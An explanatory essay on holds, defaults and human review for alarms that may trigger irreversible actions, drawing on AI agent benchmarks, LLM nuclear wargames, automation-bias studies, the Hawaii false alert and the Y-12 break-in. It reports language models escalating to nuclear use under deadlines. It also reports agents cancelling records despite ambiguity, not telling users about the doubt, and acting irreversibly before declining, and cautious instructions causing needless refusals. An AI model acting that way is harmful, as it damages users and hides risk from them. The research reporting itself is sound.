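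Designers can choose a better default against which to compare an agent's actions. For the driving agent, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, though they note that such defaults are hard to define for all tasks at once. For the bank, the default could be to keep the payment pending. Choosing a default is harder for a missile alarm, because no default is safe once the warheads arrive.

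### Instructing a language model

Designers can also instruct a language model to prefer steps it can undo. This takes little effort and is easy to change, but the model may not follow the instruction under pressure, and its untrained inclinations affect what it does in cases the instructions don't cover.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They chose simultaneously, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation had a small chance of replacing a player's choice with a more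 extreme one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table counts both sides when a model played itself, so each model has 14 results.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
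| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini reached all-out war once, by deliberate choice, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne writes in the main text that GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step both times and an accident escalated it, but writes in some footnotes that the model chose all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

The effect of deadlines is the most relevant result for alarms. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time without a deadline and every time with one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. Payne suspects that the model's training in restraint sets a threshold that time pressure can overcome, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

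The games are weaker evidence about what a model would do in a real crisis. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. The rules also favoured escalation. The player who took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a model that kept its options open tended to lose. No humans played, so the games don't show how people would respond to the same rules. But Payne cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis and very sensitive to how the researchers described the crisis.

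Payne also answers the criticism that his profiles of the two countries, modelled on the Cold War, might have led the models to act out a familiar story. He replies that the models behaved very differently from each other when given the same profiles, whichever side they played. That is good evidence that the profiles alone didn't determine the results, but the profiles could still have made all three models more warlike.

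The accidents changed a player's actions but not its sensor readings, so the games did not test how a model responds to an alarm that may be false. They are better evidence that a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another, and that any test should vary the deadline.

### Whether agents stop before a destructive step

Tests of everyday tasks are closer to the decision about alarms. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling a flight reservation for a named passenger. Sometimes two reservations matched the name, and the agent should have found out which one the user meant. The researchers varied what the search revealed and measured how often the agent went ahead. They tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models available in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

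| Reservations that match, and what the search returns | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| One match, shown | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two, but only one shown | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two, one shown with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two, one shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two, both shown | 20% | 0% |

Many of the earlier agents could report the count correctly when asked, but still cancelled the reservation in front of them. The newest models always opened the second record and then did not act. This is a large improvement, and they were still willing to act when there was only one match. However, the note made them cautious even with one match, because they couldn't check whether another reservation existed.

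No model can do well when a search returns the same result whether one record matches or two. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent must then act equally often in both cases before it asks the user anything. Under Bayes' rule, the search result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so only better evidence or a question to the user can help. Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search returned that customer first, the earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the search also checked the customer's street, agents completed about the same share of tasks as with only one such customer, as long as the user knew the street and gave it truthfully.

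When the search gave a count of two, a line in the instructions limiting agents to what the user's words authorized reduced how often earlier agents acted from 54% of cases to 9%. But it also made most of those agents hold back more often when only one reservation matched. An instruction to be careful can make agents hold back needlessly as well as act rashly less often.

Making actions reversible did not automatically make agents safer. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a tool to restore cancelled records, the agents that had been holding back acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted after a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those cases. A user who doesn't know that the agent may have cancelled the wrong flight can't ask for it to be restored.

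In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. Some agents carried out the irreversible step first and declined afterwards. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled, found no suitable seat and reported the problem, leaving the passenger without a flight.

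Training agents to ask can also fail. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained variants learned to ask when a request could refer to more than one contact. It cites earlier work in which models learned this only from explicit examples of vague requests.

### Testing the preference

None of these experiments tests the whole decision about a rare alarm. A suitable test would build on Liu and colleagues' pairs. Testers would write several versions of each alarm, changing one detail, such as a second sensor's reading or the time left, and keeping the other wording identical. That would avoid the problem with Payne's deadlines. In some cases the irreversible choice should be acting, as with missiles, and in others it should be dismissing the alarm, as with payments, so that an agent can't do well just by learning that inaction is safe.

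The score should depend on what the agent knew when it chose, not on how the alarm turned out. Testers can calculate the expected loss of each choice and record how far the loss from the agent's choice exceeds the lowest one. The table shows this calculation for the earlier example of a hold, in which either error carries a loss of 1,000. The hold itself adds a loss of 1 and provides good but imperfect evidence. A correct response after the hold prevents 95% of the harm when there is time to wait and none when there isn't.

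| Case | Extra loss from acting | From dismissing | From holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% likely to be real, time to wait | 871 | 71 | 0 |
| 10% likely to be real, no time to wait | 800 | 0 | 1 |
| 95% likely to be real, time to wait | 0 | 900 | 45 |
| 95% likely to be real, no time to wait | 0 | 900 | 901 |

In the third case, holding adds a loss of 45 because the response comes late and the evidence sometimes fails to confirm a real event. An agent that always holds does well in the first two cases, somewhat worse in the third and terribly in the fourth. An average over a realistic mix of alarms would hide its poor result in the fourth case, so testers should report each kind of case separately, including the rates of rash acts, missed events and needless holds. The table gives a needless hold a loss of only 1, but testers should assign much larger losses to holds that freeze someone's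 only account or might provoke an enemy.

The test must also include many real events, even though the agent is told they are rare. Suppose one alarm in 1,000 is real. A random sample of 2,000 alarms would contain about two real ones, which is far too few. Testers could instead run 1,000 real and 1,000 false alarms, tell the agent the true base rate, and weight the results afterwards to match that rate. Suppose the agent acts irreversibly on 2% of the false alarms (20) and dismisses 5% of the real ones (50). Among 100,000 alarms at the true base rate, it would act irreversibly on about 2,000 false alarms and dismiss five real ones. The agent should start each case with no memory of the others, or it might learn that half the alarms in the test are real.

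Testers should judge an agent by the record of its actions, since it can recommend caution after it has already acted. They should also include false alarms that every sensor supports, and false alarms during which the agent loses contact with the person who is supposed to approve the response. When no evidence can distinguish a real event from a false one, a bad result may be due to the sensors or the search tool.

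Testers would need to see an AI handle about 30,000 false alarms without acting rashly to show that it probably acts rashly in fewer than 1 in 10,000, by the statistical rule of three. Software can simulate that many alarms, but they would have to differ in ways that could affect the AI's response, because testers would learn little about how it handles unfamiliar alarms by repeating one scenario 30,000 times.

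## Human confirmation, time limits and repeated false alarms

Many holds end when a person decides whether the machine was right. If that person accepts the machine's output without checking it, the delay has achieved nothing. If nobody answers, the system needs a rule for what to do next.

### Following the machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) count the *Vincennes* shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner, and the crew overruled it.

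In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

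Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI switched in about 20% of rounds. The rate peaked at 25% for people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, while those who got none right switched over 25% of the time. Half the recommendations were correct, so the switching rate measures how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

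Kahn and colleagues looked at mistakes more directly. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They used the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to determine the answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group followed it 18.2% of the time, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

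Military training may explain part of this gap, but the cadets took the test in 2025 and the comparison group took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The comparison group got 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably misleading because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. It covers 1,592 trials for the comparison group, close to the roughly 1,560 expected under random assignment if every easy round with AI advice were counted.

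The cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). The comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. It is sensible for reviewers to consider testing, but they need the information about it to be true, and in this experiment the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others.

Both experiments may understate automation bias in real warning centres, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. They also could not show whether people miss dangers when no alarm sounds. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. This supports Falcone and colleagues' concern about warning software that is right every time it reports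 no attack.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer's approval is evidence that an alarm is real only if the reviewer is less likely to approve false alarms than real ones. Suppose an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, and a reviewer who sees only the machine's verdict approves 95% of real alarms and 90% of false ones. Approval then has a likelihood ratio of 95/90, which raises the probability that the alarm is real to 10.5%. If the reviewer can examine the sensor data and still approves 95% of real alarms but only 10% of false ones, the ratio is 9.5 and the probability rises to 51%.

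The reviewer therefore needs information beyond the machine's verdict. Raw data may show that the software misread a signal. If a sensor is faulty, its raw data may not show the fault, but a second source can. In the 2026 ship incident, officials found the mistake by going back to the underlying intelligence.

A reviewer also needs a reason to doubt an alarm. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who call for a "human in the loop" presumably imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov. But Petrov already distrusted the new satellites and had a theory of what a real attack would look like. Designers can give other reviewers a similar starting point by listing the system's known faults and asking for their own estimates before showing them the machine's.

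Explanations from the machine are a poor substitute for independent verification. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti in which the best remedies for automation bias made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. In that research, explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. Slovic and Lin (2026) also warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

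Workload limits how much checking anyone can do. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven targeting system needed only 20 people to match a 2003 targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000. If the number of targets is the same, each person has about a hundred times as many to check. Not every failure is the reviewer's fault. Commanders may instruct staff, in written procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, and even an unbiased reviewer who follows those procedures will approve the system's mistakes.

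### Separating assessment from response

A well-informed reviewer may still judge an alarm badly if they also have to choose the response. Senators Hart and Goldwater considered this problem after the false alarms of June 1980. The Air Force had divided management of its warning equipment among several commands, and the senators wanted to put one commander in charge. An obvious candidate was Strategic Air Command, which would also have had to respond to an attack.

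The senators recommended keeping the job of judging whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding, whoever managed the equipment. People would do both jobs under "incredible tension and pressure", and the two involve different considerations. Nobody the senators consulted disagreed, but there had been little or no formal study. The senators called their conclusion intuitive and asked for more research.

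Decision theory supports their intuition. The probability *p* depends on the evidence, and the threshold for acting depends on the losses *A* and *M*. If one person handles both, fear of one error can distort the estimate, as happened when the small language models mentioned earlier changed their probabilities after learning the losses. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of attack, but an officer who dreads missing one reports 20%. A commander whose threshold is 10% will then act because the harm of a missed attack was counted twice, in the officer's estimate and in the threshold.

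Separating roles can also stop information from reaching the people who need it. In 2012, intruders reached a uranium store at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found that one contractor managed the cameras and sensors and another supplied the guards. Guards often learned that equipment was broken only when they tried to check an alarm with it. An assessor and a commander should make separate judgements, but both need to know which sensors are working.

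### When nobody answers

A reviewer may be overloaded, asleep or cut off. If no answer arrives in time, the system can *release* the hold and treat the alarm as false, *renew* the hold, or *escalate* the case to someone else. It could also act on the alarm. Nuclear forces would do this under the delayed launch order that some analysts prefer to a system like Perimeter.

The right default depends on which error is worse and how much harm the waiting does.

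| Losses | Default | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a false alarm is far worse | Release, but keep watching | A missile launch |
| Missing a real event is far worse, and waiting does little harm | Renew a limited number of times while escalating | A large, non-urgent transfer to a new account |
| Waiting does serious and growing harm | Escalate early, and release whatever is not under suspicion | A freeze on someone's only account |
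| Both errors are ruinous | Escalate to someone on duty, with a fallback chosen in advance | Shutting down a hospital's network during a suspected cyberattack |

Renewing a hold is worthwhile only if someone is likely enough to use the extra time. Suppose a £10,000 payment has a 1.5% chance of being fraudulent, and refusing a genuine payment would do £500 of harm. Releasing it has an expected loss of £150 and refusing it about £490, so without more evidence the bank should release it. If another day's delay costs a genuine customer £40, renewing the hold adds an expected loss of about £39. A reviewer who always answered correctly would prevent the £150 expected loss, so the bank should renew only if the chance of an answer that day is above 26%. After several days without an answer, the chance is probably lower than that.

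Every hold should therefore have an expiry date, so that someone has to justify continuing it. Otherwise it can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. This happened to stopgap measures at Y-12, where managers could send a guard to look at an area when its camera broke. One official told the inspectors that cost could keep the equipment from ever being repaired, making the stopgap permanent. A fixed camera covering the place where the intruders got in had been out of service for about six months.

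FINRA's rule for brokerage firms is a good model because it requires more support the longer a hold lasts. Escalation also needs a limit, because the last person in the chain may not answer either. The system should contact that person early enough to find someone else before the deadline.

### A false alert with no correction ready

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency realised its mistake within about two minutes but took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. The times below come from *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

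| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | A supervisor starts an unannounced drill during a shift change. The recording says "exercise", but also "this is not a drill". |
| 8:07 | A warning officer sends a real alert. |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false. |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert. This stops further transmission but sends no all-clear. |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter. |
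| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss how to send a correction through the alert systems. |
| 8:30 | They call the federal emergency agency, which agrees within a minute on the type of message to use. |
| 8:31 | An official begins creating the correction. |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out. |

The software showed the officer the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The same prompt appeared before a test, so it could not reveal the mistake. The officer later reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and believing the attack was real. The FCC's investigators could not interview the officer to check this account.

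Two other officers heard the recording and knew it was a drill. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. That is probably right, because the second officer would have had different information. A second approval would not have helped if everyone in the room had misheard the recording. In a real attack, waiting for an absent colleague could use up time that people needed to reach shelter, so the rule is safest when two qualified officers are always at their posts.

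A public warning can be hard to reverse quickly if no correction has been planned. The agency had not planned for a false alert, so its staff had to work out the procedure and write the message while residents were still looking for shelter. It has since prepared a template for corrections and now requires two officers to approve every alert and test. McGinnis recommended sending corrections through the same systems as the original alert, since someone who received the warning by phone might never see a correction on Twitter.

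### How false alarms weaken the response

The Hawaii alert may also have made people less likely to believe the next one. The FCC's 2018 Senate testimony, *This is Not a Drill*, called it a "cry of 'wolf'" that damaged the credibility of emergency messages.

*Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté‐Cornell, 1986) presents a model for choosing how sensitive a warning system should be. A more sensitive system gives people more time to act but also raises more false alarms. People remember those alarms, and fewer of them respond to the next one. The model combines signal quality, people's response and the consequences to find the best warning threshold.

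Suppose one setting gives an hour's warning, enough for 90% of those who respond to reach safety. Nine in ten of its alarms are false, so only 40% of people respond, and it saves 36% of the population. A less sensitive setting gives 20 minutes, enough for 60% of those who respond. Only half its alarms are false, so 80% of people respond, and it saves 48%. The earlier warning would save more people if everyone responded, but over time the later one saves more.

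Hospitals have a similar problem called *alarm fatigue*. *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis* (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018) describes the death of a heart patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in 2010. The patient's heart rate fell for 20 minutes before it stopped, and none of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the beeps or seeing the warnings on the hallway signs. People may also switch alarms off. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the gas alarm had for a year been set to a mode that kept false alarms from waking the crew.

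Y-12 had hundreds of false alarms a month. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences around the uranium store and set off several alarms. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another checked with a movable camera but did not notice the intruders it showed. Guards heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance.

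The inspectors reported one senior official's view that false alarms and too many stopgap measures may have made the guards complacent. A separate government review, obtained by the trade publication Exchange Monitor (2023), also blamed high false alarm rates, along with broken cameras and the guards' poor response. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General (2015) later found that a security upgrade at the site had kept old sensors and wiring, which significantly increased the number of false or nuisance alarms.

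The guards were right to think that any one alarm was almost certainly false, but wrong to treat that low probability as a reason not to look. If the site had 300 false alarms a month and one intrusion every ten years, only about 1 alarm in 36,000 would be real. But looking out of a window takes perhaps a minute, so checking all 36,000 would take 600 hours over a decade. That is little time for a site that planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 alone.

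Reducing false alarms is the most direct remedy, and Y-12 took steps to do this after the break-in. Adding detectors can make the problem worse, because each one produces false alarms. Managers can also stage intrusions. Ten a month among 300 false alarms would mean that guards had something to find in about 3% of alarms, and would show how often they look. Dillon and colleagues note that the chance of a guard ignoring an alarm is harder to estimate than the chance of the alarm sounding. Y-12's equipment tests checked only whether a device was sending a signal, not whether all its features worked.

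### How an opponent can exploit delay

An opponent who knows that alarms lead to holds can trigger alarms deliberately. Suppose a bank's reviewers can check 100 flagged payments a day and normally receive 80. If criminals trigger another 920 alarms in a day, reviewers who pick at random will check only one in ten of the 1,000. So many alarms can also lead managers to relax the rules or staff to stop looking. An attacker might also use false data to create the kind of confusion that worried Hart and Goldwater in 1980.

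The apparent attacker may not be the real opponent. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) describes the old fear of a *catalytic* nuclear war, in which a third party deliberately sets off a war or crisis between two nuclear states because it expects to benefit. In this case delay is mostly protective, because it gives both states time to find out who is responsible.

Designers can limit how many holds any one source may trigger, so that a flood of reports from a few accounts does not stop everyone's payments. But if the system releases every case above the limit, an opponent can use up the limit before attacking. It would be safer to set separate limits for different kinds of case, reserve some reviewers for the largest possible losses, and escalate when alarms exceed the usual number.

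Attackers can prepare more easily for predictable checks. The rules at Y-12 barred guards from assessing alarms with moving cameras, partly because an intruder could watch where a camera was pointing and avoid it. Choosing at random among several independent checks makes preparation harder. If there are four checks and an attacker can beat only one, a single attempt succeeds 25% of the time. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 94%, so the system also has to limit repeated attempts. Dillon and colleagues warn that attackers who find airport passenger screening too hard may try another route, such as checked baggage.

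Opponents can also exploit the waiting time. If a hold always ends in release after three days, a scammer only has to keep the victim convinced for that long. In a military crisis, an attacker may try to leave less time for checking. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that Russia's advances in hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons have helped cut the time available to verify an alert to its shortest since the Cold War. Attacks on satellites could also remove one of the two sources that officers are supposed to compare.

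The best use of the wait is to reduce the harm a real attack could do. A company that suspects an intruder can make an offline copy of its data while it investigates, and a bank can ask the receiving bank to watch the suspicious account. Military commanders can move aircraft or leaders to safety, though they should prefer steps an opponent will not mistake for preparations to attack.
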